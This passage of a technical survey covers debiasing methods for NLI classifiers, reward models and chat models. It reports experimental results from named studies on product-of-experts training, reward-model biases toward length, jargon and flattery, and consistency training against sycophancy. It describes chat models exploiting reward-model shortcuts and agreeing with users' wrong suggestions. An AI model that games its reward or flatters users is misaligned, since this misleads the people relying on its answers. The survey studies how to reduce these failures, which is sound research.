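On Adversarial SQuAD, the product alone raised the score by less than a point, and it lowered the score on ordinary questions by more than five points. The combined loss raised the Adversarial SQuAD score by 2.8 points. Sanh and colleagues suggest that TinyBERT had in this case learned some useful information that the main model should not discard entirely.

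### How weak the model should be

Sanh and colleagues also tried larger weak models. With a 41.4-million-parameter weak model, the main model got 97% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, but only 3% of the entailed pairs. It scored 28% on MNLI, which is worse than guessing.

As the weak model gets stronger, it classifies more of the training data correctly and confidently, so the main model learns mostly from the few examples that remain. Training both models on the same data may make this worse, because a larger model can memorise labels and become overconfident about them. Utama and colleagues reduce that risk by training the weak model on a small sample and using its predictions on examples outside that sample.

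Sanh and colleagues found that the weak model's confident errors were mostly on examples that are hard to learn, a group known to contain many wrong labels. Like AFLite, the method can't separate useful exceptions from labelling mistakes, so the remaining examples include some bad ones.

The product of experts also needs enough training examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong label. Sanh and colleagues planted a label code in 20,000 MNLI examples and found that the product was more robust to it than ordinary training when the code was right at least 60% of the time. As that share approached 100%, the product's accuracy dropped too, because few examples remained in which the code was wrong.

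If a weak model removes too much, the developer can reduce its influence during training. Utama and colleagues raise the weak model's probabilities to a power that falls gradually from 1 to 0.8, then rescale them to sum to 1. By the end, a prediction of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has become 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08. This raised the product-of-experts model's accuracy on MNLI from 80.7% to 81.9% but lowered its HANS score from 68.5% to 66.8%. When they used reweighting on a duplicate-question task, letting the power fall to zero brought the original failures back, so a model can still pick up a shortcut late in training.

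### Easy examples that the main model solves differently

Weak-model debiasing treats an example as suspect when the weak model gets it right. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested whether an ordinary BERT model solves such examples the same way the weak model does. They removed one word at a time from examples that both models classified correctly, and compared how much each removal changed the two models' scores for the correct label.

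On MNLI, the models relied on clearly different words in 32% of these examples, whether the weak model was TinyBERT or a hypothesis-only model. On FEVER, the share was about a third with a claim-only model and close to half with TinyBERT. Two people judged 1,000 of the comparisons and agreed well with the automatic measure.

In one contradiction, the weak model relied mostly on "never", while the main model, BERT, also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis. But relying on different words does not prove that BERT uses the sentences' meaning. As Amirkhani and Pilehvar acknowledge, it could be using another shortcut. A third is therefore an upper estimate of the share of easy MNLI examples that debiasing wastes.

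Modarressi and colleagues address this problem with a guided loss that compares word importance during training. Later methods are designed to improve the weak model or to use its predictions differently.

### One bias expert per label

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, argue that a three-way classifier is a poor detector of shortcuts because its probabilities must add up to 1. For example, if a neutral pair has neither high word overlap nor a negation, a weak model can confidently label it neutral by ruling out the other two labels. Product-of-experts training then treats the pair as biased.

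One method trains a separate small classifier, called a bias expert, for each label. One expert separates entailment from the other labels, and the others do the same for contradiction and neutral. An ordinary weak model first estimates q, the probability of each example's correct label. Each expert's training then weights examples of its own label by q^α and all others by (1 − q)^α, with α = 0.2 on MNLI. This emphasises typical examples of its own label and unusual examples of the others. A softmax combines the experts' outputs into one set of probabilities for the product.

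The main model scored 82.7% on MNLI and 72.6% on HANS. Its accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs was 51.8%, up from 41.4% with the combined loss of Sanh and colleagues, while its accuracy on the entailed pairs was only one point lower. A greater tendency to reject entailment therefore explains little of the improvement.

Using separate experts without the special weights gave 70.0%, and using the weights without separate experts gave 68.5%. The result also depends on smaller choices. The HANS score was 69.4% without a correction for the unequal numbers of examples on each side of an expert's decision, and 69.6% with another way of combining the experts. Jeon and colleagues point out that most challenge sets have no validation data for making such choices.

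*End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) builds the bias model on the main model's own shallow layers and trains the two together, so it needs no separate weak model.

### Mixing typical and unusual examples

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, use a weak model only to sort the training data. Examples it gets right form the majority, and those it gets wrong form the minority. During training, the method replaces the main model's representation of each majority example i with

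zᵢ = (1 − λ)f(xᵢ) + λf(xⱼ),

where f is the main model's encoder, j is a random minority example with the same label, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. Suppose i is an entailed pair with full word overlap, and j is the tomato-throwing premise with the food-fight hypothesis, which share few words. The mixture still represents entailment, but overlap is a weaker part of it. The majority example keeps at least half the weight, so the model continues to learn from it.

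This method, InterpoLL, scored 84.6% on MNLI and 75.6% on HANS, compared with 84.9% and 62.4% for ordinary training. In the same experiments, Sanh and colleagues' weak-learner method scored 83.8% and 71.8%. InterpoLL also helped larger models, raising the HANS score of T5 with 3 billion parameters from 78.9% to 84.5%.

Tests on text from other sources better measure how models handle new wordings. Across six tasks, average accuracy was 69.3% with ordinary training, 69.5% with the weak learner and 72.4% with InterpoLL. In this comparison, the weak learner's large gain on HANS came with almost no general improvement.

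The choice of weak model mattered little for InterpoLL. HANS scores stayed between 74.8% and 75.6% with sorting models of different sizes and when the main model did the sorting. One likely reason is that the sorting model's confidence is not used in the loss.

Some of the other results need independent confirmation. When Korakakis and colleagues gave 5% of the training examples wrong labels, ordinary BERT's MNLI accuracy fell from 84.9% to 41.8%, while InterpoLL scored 64.8%. Such a large drop from so few wrong labels is surprising and may be due to a problem with the training setup.

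### Choosing between a named cue and a weak model

The table compares BERT's scores under both kinds of method. Jeon and colleagues collected all but the last row, which comes from Korakakis and colleagues. The methods in the three rows for a briefly trained model also gradually reduce that model's influence.

| Training | Cue named in advance | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 84.5 | 62.4 |
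| Reweighting, overlap features | Yes | 83.5 | 69.2 |
| Product, overlap features | Yes | 82.9 | 67.9 |
| Confidence regularisation, overlap features | Yes | 84.3 | 69.1 |
| Reweighting, briefly trained model | No | 82.3 | 69.7 |
| Product, briefly trained model | No | 81.9 | 66.8 |
| Confidence regularisation, briefly trained model | No | 84.3 | 67.1 |
| Product and ordinary loss, TinyBERT | No | 83.3 | 67.9 |
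| Shallow layers of the main model | No | 83.2 | 71.2 |
| Bias experts | No | 82.7 | 72.6 |
| InterpoLL | No | 84.6 | 75.6 |

On HANS, methods that named the cue did little or no better than those that used weak models in 2020, and the later methods did better. Results with named features also depend on the loss. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019), a bias-only model with four overlap features raised the HANS score by 4.4 points with the product-of-experts loss and by 7.4 with another loss.

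On FEVER, specifying the shortcut helped more than leaving it unspecified. In the results that Sanh and colleagues list, a product of experts with a bias model for the claim's wording raised accuracy on the symmetric test from 56.5% to 66.3% and lowered it on ordinary FEVER by 1.5 points. Their own method, which used TinyBERT as the bias model, raised symmetric accuracy from 55.1% to 60.0% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.6 points.

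Weak models may have an advantage when several cues are present. Utama and colleagues trained models on MNLI with confidence regularisation and tested them on four other NLI datasets. With overlap features, accuracy rose by more than a point on two datasets and fell by about half a point on the other two. With a briefly trained weak model, it rose on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. But when Sanh and colleagues trained on SNLI, a product of experts with TinyBERT raised accuracy on science questions from 69.7% to 74.1% and lowered it on a diagnostic set of varied inferences from 55.3% to 49.3%.

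These results suggest some practical rules:

- If a program can compute the cue and it is the main concern, use a bias-only model restricted to that cue. Five overlap features cannot learn much of the real task, so the main model has less useful information to lose.
- If the cue is known only through its failures, or several cues are likely, use a weak model. Use some of the collected failures to check it in step 2, and keep others with different wordings for the final test.
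- If accuracy on ordinary data matters most, try confidence regularisation or InterpoLL before a plain product.
- If almost every training example fits the cue, collect or write exceptions first, because all of these methods need them to learn from.

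## Debiasing reward models

A reward model scores answers in place of a human judge. Developers use the scores to train a chat model or to choose among its answers, so a shortcut in the reward model can spread to everything the chat model writes. Length, lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery can all become shortcuts, because each may be more common in the preferred answers in the training data without making those answers better.

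### How style earns a higher score

When a person has compared two answers to the same question, choosing answer w and rejecting answer l, the standard loss is

−log σ(r_w − r_l),

where r is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference into the model's probability that a person prefers w. Features that both answers share cancel out. A feature that chosen answers have more often than rejected ones earns points.

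Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, counted features such as lists and jargon in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train many leading open reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. If a reward model could score answers only by whether they contained a list, its loss would be lowest when a list added log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points, to the reward. By the same calculation, jargon would add 0.18 points.

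Even a small bonus for lists can decide every close comparison. When two answers are equally good, the reward model always ranks the list first, although people chose the list only about two thirds of the time. Training a chat model to raise its reward score then amplifies this mild preference. When Shinoda and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on answers ranked by GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, Gemma's answers to a set of test questions became 16% longer, and the number of bold-text markers per answer rose from 14.8 to 21.2.

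The reasons for the other shortcuts are less certain. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters take length as a sign of thoroughness, and that vague claims avoid criticism because they are hard to prove wrong. Raters may also like answers that agree with them, which can later make the chat model sycophantic.

### Comparing rewritten answers

To measure how much a reward model relies on one feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues built pairs of answers in four steps:

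1. GPT-4o answers a question.
2. It rewrites the answer to add more of the feature, for example by replacing plain words with technical terms.
3. It rewrites that version again to take the feature out.
4. The reward model scores the two rewritten versions.

The comparison leaves out the original answer because rewriting can also change other things, such as fluency. Both compared versions went through the editor, so most of these side effects should cancel out.

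The tests used 100 pairs of answers for each feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which answer was better. For vagueness, three of the researchers judged the pairs because the questions required expertise in language processing research, but they also knew the hypothesis.

Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives a higher score to the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which it gives a higher score to the version that most people like less. A perfect model would have zero miscalibration and the same skew as people.

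Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs on average. The rate was above 50% for both jargon and vagueness. For jargon, the models scored the technical version higher 47.5% of the time, while people preferred it 20.9% of the time. Two judges choosing independently at these rates would disagree on 48.5% of pairs, so the models' choices about jargon had no visible relation to people's.

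When the chat models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as judges, they preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Using such models to label preference data could therefore introduce a stronger bias toward flattery than human labels have.

### Adding the bias to rejected answers

To debias the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues started with Skywork pairs in which neither answer shows the bias. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to show it and left the chosen answer unchanged. They then fine-tuned the models on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs per feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

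| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists and other structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of whether reward models pick the better answer, hardly changed.

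Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. Before the repair, the models favoured structured answers about as often as people did and flattering ones less often, so lowering the skew moved them away from human judgement. The explanation is plausible, but the increases could be due to chance because both intervals include zero. The same is true of the improvement for length.

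The new pairs make overcorrection likely because the biased answer is always the rejected one. Suppose the chosen answer scores one point higher and the bias already has no effect on the score. The loss still pushes the biased answer's score down with a strength of 1 − σ(1), or 0.27, so the reward model learns to penalize the bias. For length, vagueness and flattery, the fine-tuning data contained no other pairs that could prevent this. For structure and jargon, it included 250 ordinary examples. A developer could reduce the problem by also adding the bias to some chosen answers, so that it appears equally often in chosen and rejected answers.

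Even where miscalibration clearly improved, the models may not have become better at judging individual answers. After the repair, they preferred jargon in about 22% of pairs, and their disagreement with people fell by 17 points. Choosing jargon less often would have lowered disagreement by 15 points even if the models' choices were still unrelated to people's.

For flattery, agreement with human judges is also a questionable goal. A reward model that matched the judges perfectly would prefer the flattering answer half the time. A developer who wants less flattery than the judges favor could count the lower skew as a success, even though miscalibration is higher.

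Correcting for length, jargon and vagueness together worked almost as well as correcting for each separately. Skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2% for length (people's skew was 33.7%), from 47.5% to about 23% for jargon and from about 61% to 38.5% for vagueness. RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%. GPT-4o used the same rewriting instructions for the training and test pairs, so these results do not show how the models would score padding or jargon from another writer.

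### Pairing changes in quality with ties

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, propose a method called Crome that does not require a list of biases. It adds pairs that differ in quality and pairs that should tie:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these qualities. The better version becomes the chosen answer.
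3. The developer takes two answers from the original or new pairs and attaches an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use for that question, so the label is a tie.
4. An ordinary reward model ranks the new pairs. The developer keeps those it gets wrong or is unsure about and trains the final model on them and the original data.

For a tie, the loss is

−½[log σ(r₁ − r₂) + log σ(r₂ − r₁)].

It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points.

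The ties are needed because changing an answer's quality often changes its style too. A clearer answer may also be longer, so the pairs from step 2 could teach the model to reward length. When the same two answers are paired with an unrelated question, the clearer one is still longer but its clarity no longer helps, so the loss discourages any bonus for length.

When two answers are labelled a tie because they are paired with an unrelated question, a reward model could satisfy the label by giving every irrelevant answer the same low score, while still rewarding length in relevant ones. A variant of Crome avoids this by keeping the original question. It rewrites the rejected answer to match the content of the chosen one, leaves its style alone and labels the pair a tie. This variant did best on reWordBench, which tests whether a ranking stays the same after changes that preserve meaning, while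 the version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. The rewritten answer may not match the chosen one exactly in quality, so the tie label may be slightly wrong.

The table shows RewardBench accuracy for reward models based on Gemma 2 9B and trained with the pairwise loss above. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers to other questions.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
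|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Crome's lead over RRM comes from the safety questions. RRM was about a point ahead on the other three categories combined. With a second type of model, which reads both answers together, Crome led in all four categories and scored 87.8% overall, compared with 82.5% for RRM.

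Srivastava and colleagues used reWordBench to test Crome on cues it had not been trained on. The benchmark changes inputs in 23 ways, including paraphrases, odd punctuation and irrelevant text or code. Crome was more accurate than the other methods on 21 of these changes, by up to 9.1 points on average. But its accuracy still fell by 19.8% from RewardBench to reWordBench, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so much of its advantage comes from higher accuracy on RewardBench. Stability under small changes also does not show whether a model prefers a long, wrong answer to a short, correct one. The main results group questions by subject, not by whether style favours the better answer.

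Srivastava and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of style features. The proof assumes that edits are ideal, changing one quality at a time, and that a change in quality never causes a change in style. The second assumption fails in the example of the clearer but longer answer.

### Correcting for length

If length is the main problem, a developer can correct for it directly. The simplest method subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each character, such as 0.001 points, so an extra 1,000 characters lowers the reward by one point. Another method, local regression, estimates the effect of length from answers of similar length and subtracts that estimate.

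Zhao and colleagues' method trains a small network to predict the reward from length alone. They found that scores rose steeply with length for short answers, levelled off for longer ones and sometimes fell slightly for the longest. A fixed penalty per character therefore penalises long answers too much, because extra length no longer raises their scores.

Their method alternates between two models, training each for eight steps at a time. The small network learns to match the reward model's current scores as closely as length allows. The reward model then minimises

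−log σ(r_w − r_l) + |ρ(r, r̂)|,

where r̂ is the network's prediction and ρ is the correlation between the predictions and the scores in a batch. The network keeps learning, so it can detect a new relation to length if one appears as the old one weakens.

In test pairs from Anthropic's human preference data, people preferred the longer answer 58% of the time. A reward model that always chose the longer answer would therefore be 58% accurate overall, with 100% accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer answer and 0% on the rest. The new loss lowered accuracy on the first group and raised it on the second, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

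Zhao and colleagues interpret the loss on the first group as the removal of a shortcut, but some of what was removed may have been real evidence of quality. If longer answers are more complete on average, even a perfect reward model would give scores that correlate with length. Forcing the correlation to zero would then penalise good answers for being thorough.

### Suppressing neurons that track style

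Shinoda and colleagues' neuron method targets length, the number of paragraphs, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. They measure how strongly each neuron's activity correlates with each of these cues on 500 RewardBench examples. They then select the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations and fix each one's activity at its median whenever the reward model scores an answer.

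The selected neurons make up 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and less than 0.1% in FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3. Most are in early layers, which suggests that the models detect style before they process much of the content.

The table compares this method with the two simpler length corrections on the rest of RewardBench.

| Reward model and correction | Longer answer is better | Shorter answer is better | Overall |
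|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 89.9% | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| GRM, fixed length penalty | 88.1% | 91.0% | 89.1% |
| GRM, local regression | 90.6% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| GRM, neurons suppressed | 90.2% | 89.4% | 89.1% |
| FsfairX, none | 95.1% | 77.9% | 86.7% |
| FsfairX, fixed length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 89.7% |
| FsfairX, local regression | 93.5% | 86.0% | 90.1% |
| FsfairX, neurons suppressed | 95.3% | 78.0% | 86.8% |

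Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that suppressing neurons avoids a trade-off between accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is better and accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better, but it also changed very little. FsfairX was 17 points less accurate when the shorter answer was better, and suppressing neurons closed almost none of that gap. The length corrections raised accuracy on those pairs by seven to eight points and lowered it by less than two points when the longer answer was better.

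Suppressing neurons slightly lowered accuracy when paragraph count was misleading, meaning the better answer had fewer paragraphs. GRM's accuracy on these cases fell from 90.7% to 89.6%, and FsfairX's from 75.6% to 74.9%. The fixed length penalty raised FsfairX's accuracy on them to 86.6%, probably because long answers tend to have more paragraphs.

Length corrections can go too far. RM-Bench has an easy set, in which the better answer is the more elaborately styled one, and a hard set, in which the worse answer is. Local regression raised FsfairX's accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% on the hard set but lowered it from 88.4% to 59.6% on the easy set. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, but the model went from favouring elaborate answers to favouring plain ones, an overcorrection also seen in classifiers.

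### Searching for biases nobody has named

Shinoda and colleagues treat only cues from a list drawn up in advance. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to suggest which behaviours a particular reward model scores highly. Given a question and two answers, the language model describes behaviours that might explain why one answer scored higher.

The researchers test each suggestion in both directions. They add the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and remove it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Suggestions that pass both tests become preferred examples for further training, and those that fail become rejected ones. For FsfairX, this training raised the share of a 4-billion-parameter explainer's suggestions that passed both tests from 32.3% to 48.4%, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o.

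A behaviour that passes is not necessarily a bias. In one example, the question was why cattle can fly, and adding a sentence that they cannot raised the score from 0.3 to 3.0. The reward model was right to prefer this. He and colleagues therefore keep only behaviours from pairs in which the reward model disagreed with people. From 50 pairs scored by one Mistral-based reward model, another language model condensed the results into six biases:

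- padding an answer with extra words
- using polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating details from the question
- adding related topics that nobody asked about
- sounding more certain or urgent
- adding precise estimates of uncertainty

Adding "80–90% confidence" to an answer without any basis makes it seem better than it is, but a justified estimate is useful. A reward model trained to penalize confidence estimates in general could discourage honest uncertainty.

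To repair the reward model, He and colleagues also rewrite rejected answers to contain the bias. A second check by GPT-4o removes pairs in which the chosen answer has the bias too or is no longer better. They mix the 528 to 811 remaining pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones, which gives some protection against overcorrection. For comparison, they train another model on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary.

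The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench, which test whether superficial features mislead a reward model, and on JudgeBench, which tests general ability. The three scores for each benchmark are for the model with no further training, after training on ordinary pairs only, and after training on the mixture.

| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
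| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork 1.7B | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

Training on ordinary data also produced more than half of each improvement on RewardHackBench. The targeted pairs added most on JudgeBiasBench, except for the Skywork model, which was already the most accurate. Its RewardHackBench scores also fell from 79.5% to 77.1% on sycophancy and from 80.3% to 79.8% on style.

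Some gains extended beyond the treated biases. FsfairX's accuracy on cases with broken reasoning rose from 77.1% to 81.4%, while training on ordinary data left it unchanged. He et al. do not separate cases where a bias accompanies the better answer from those where it accompanies the worse one, so a model that had started to penalise polished or detailed answers could still do well on the two bias tests.

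### Effects on the language model

Neither Bharadwaj and colleagues nor He and colleagues trained a language model with their repaired reward models. Srivastava and colleagues used Crome for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. When Gemma 2 9B wrote 32 answers per question, GPT-4 rated Crome's pick above the ordinary reward model's in 44.8% of cases and below it in 21.9%, with ties in the rest. The answers Crome picked also complied with fewer harmful requests, without refusing noticeably more harmless ones.

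Best-of-N is a weaker test of a reward model than training, because it only selects among answers the language model already writes. Training can push the language model towards new ways of exploiting the score.

Zhao et al. and Shinoda et al. went further by using a reward model to label pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then training a language model on those pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). Zhao et al. report shorter answers and a higher length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers.

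Shinoda and colleagues give a more detailed comparison. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against its own.

| Reward model and correction | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 26.1% | 32.1% | 1,968 |
| GRM, none | 37.5% | 47.5% | 2,193 |
| GRM, fixed length penalty | 44.5% | 40.2% | 1,571 |
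| GRM, local regression | 39.8% | 47.6% | 2,119 |
| GRM, neurons suppressed | 41.9% | 50.1% | 2,201 |
| FsfairX, none | 37.8% | 49.7% | 2,368 |
| FsfairX, fixed length penalty | 44.0% | 46.9% | 1,881 |
| FsfairX, local regression | 43.1% | 47.1% | 1,929 |
| FsfairX, neurons suppressed | 39.5% | 51.2% | 2,345 |

Which method looks best depends on the measure. The fixed penalty had the highest length-controlled win rate here and in both experiments with Gemma 2 9B. Suppressing neurons had the highest raw win rate in three of the four experiments, but the answers were almost as long as with the uncorrected reward model. Suppressing neurons changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by one point or less, with three gains and one loss.

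Overcorrection in the reward model also affected the language model. GRM preferred the longer answer in 54.9% of the pairs it labeled without the length penalty, but in only 25.7% with it. Gemma 2's answers to the test questions then became 10% shorter than before any DPO training. They also contained more exclamation marks, 0.66 per answer compared with 0.50 after training with the uncorrected GRM. This increase was small, about one extra mark in every six answers, and did not occur with FsfairX.

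A reward model's benchmark score poorly predicts how well it will train a language model. A 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 96.6% on RewardBench, compared with 89.0% for GRM. But Llama 3 reached a length-controlled win rate of 40.6% when trained on the 70-billion-parameter model's labels, 41.9% on labels from GRM with suppressed neurons, and 44.5% on labels from GRM with the length penalty.

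## Training chat models to ignore irrelevant wording

A chat model's answer can depend on parts of the prompt that are irrelevant to the question, such as the user's guess or the phrasing of an instruction. Training with a reward model that favours agreement may have caused some of this behaviour, but a developer can also address it in the chat model itself.

The simplest treatment is consistency fine-tuning, which Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, carry out in three steps:

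1. Ask the model a question without the cue and save its response, including its reasoning.
2. Add the cue to the question.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved response to the prompt with the cue.

| Stage | Prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | "Which planet has the shortest year? (A) Venus (B) Mercury (C) Mars (D) Earth" | "Planets nearer the Sun orbit faster, and Mercury is the nearest. The answer is B." |
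| Cue added, before training | Same question, then "I think it's A, but what do you think?" | "Venus is close to the Sun and orbits quickly. The answer is A." |
| Training example | Same prompt as in the second row | Same response as in the first row |

The method doesn't require anyone to supply the correct answer, but if the model's first response was wrong, the model learns to repeat the mistake when the cue is present. The method also needs a version of the prompt without the cue. No such version exists when the model has a preference about the order of the options, because options always come in some order.

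### Ignoring a suggestion or opposing it

Suppose a model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly without a suggestion and spreads its errors evenly over the other options. It then picks any particular wrong option 10% of the time. Its response to suggestions shows what it has learned:

| Behaviour | Picks the suggested answer when it is wrong | Picks the suggested answer when it is right |
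|---|---|---|
| Follows suggestions | More than 10% | More than 70% |
| Ignores suggestions | 10% | 70% |
| Opposes suggestions | Less than 10% | Less than 70% |

Most tests use only wrong suggestions, where a model that opposes the user looks even better than one that ignores them.

The training data can teach the model either to ignore the user's suggestion or to avoid it. If the developer picks the suggested option at random, it matches the saved answer 25% of the time, the same as any other option, so the model gains nothing by using it. If the suggestion is always wrong, it matches the saved answer only 10% of the time, so the model can lower its loss by avoiding whatever the user suggests. Chua and colleagues chose random suggestions for this reason.

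### Synthetic data against sycophancy

An earlier method also made the user's opinion uninformative, but relied on known answers. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) turned labeled examples from 17 datasets into true and false claims, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. In each prompt, an invented professor agreed or disagreed with the claim, and the correct response depended only on whether the claim was true.

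They first removed every claim that the model judged wrongly when the prompt contained no opinion. If a model can't tell whether a claim is true, the training answers seem to match the user's opinion at random. Without this step, a Flan-PaLM model with 62 billion parameters behaved erratically after training.

The main test used 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the user gave no opinion, all the models except the smallest, which had 8 billion parameters, rejected nearly all of the sums. When the user agreed with a false sum, these larger models tended to accept it. After training, they rejected almost all the sums whatever the user said, although the training data contained no arithmetic, while the smallest model accepted every one.

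Since all the sums were false, a model that had learned to disagree with every user would also have scored perfectly. Wei and colleagues did not test true sums accompanied by a user's opinion, because the models could not reliably recognise true sums even when no opinion was given. They also used one prompt format throughout, so the results show transfer to a new task but not to new wording.

### Transfer to cues absent from training

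Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 pairs with a suggested answer in the prompt, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions. To vary the suggestion, they used 64 paraphrases written by GPT-4 and put them at different places in the prompt. They trained a control model on its own responses to prompts without the suggestion.

The tests covered nine cues on tasks that were not in the training data. For most cues, the table shows how many percentage points more often the model picked a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and answer order, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

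| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt attributes a wrong answer to the model | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Worked example has a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Black square marks an answer | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Outcome of a bet suggests whether it was wise | 34 | 33 | 25 |
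| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Order of two answers | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The average for untrained cues fell by 16 points, but the control accounts for five of them. The average fell by 37% when training used paraphrases of the trained cue, but by only about 20% when it used a single version.

The remaining 3 points for the trained cue suggest that the model had not learned to oppose suggestions overall, since that would have pushed the figure below zero. It could still have followed suggestions on some questions and opposed them on others, with the two effects nearly canceling out. The "Are you sure?" result is harder to interpret because that test included only questions the model had first answered correctly. A model that had stopped correcting its mistakes would also do well on it.

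The model showed some signs of ignoring too much. Its accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that require repeating a user's mistake exactly. General instruction-following scores hardly changed when the training data included ordinary instructions.

The training did not make the model more consistent when the question itself was reworded. Chua and colleagues asked each of 600 questions in ten wordings and measured the entropy of the answers, which is zero when all ten answers are the same. The entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, the same as for the control.

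### Results on Gemma and Gemini

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared this method with activation consistency training, which acts on the model's internal activations. It penalises the squared difference between the activations for the two prompts, over the tokens at the end that both prompts share, so it needs no saved response.

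They also tried DPO, with the response to the clean prompt as preferred and the response to the prompt with the cue as rejected. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong suggested answer on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, followed by its accuracy on the same questions without suggestions.

| Model | Before | Response consistency | Activation consistency | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
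| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 72.0 / 60.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 71.9 / 77.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 66.1 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 72.5 / 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 73.0 / 89.6 |

Both consistency methods helped the Gemma models considerably. Gemini had less room to improve, and only training on responses clearly improved its resistance. DPO worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini much more sycophantic.

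The training responses should come from the model being trained. Gemini's MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when Irpan and colleagues trained it on answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

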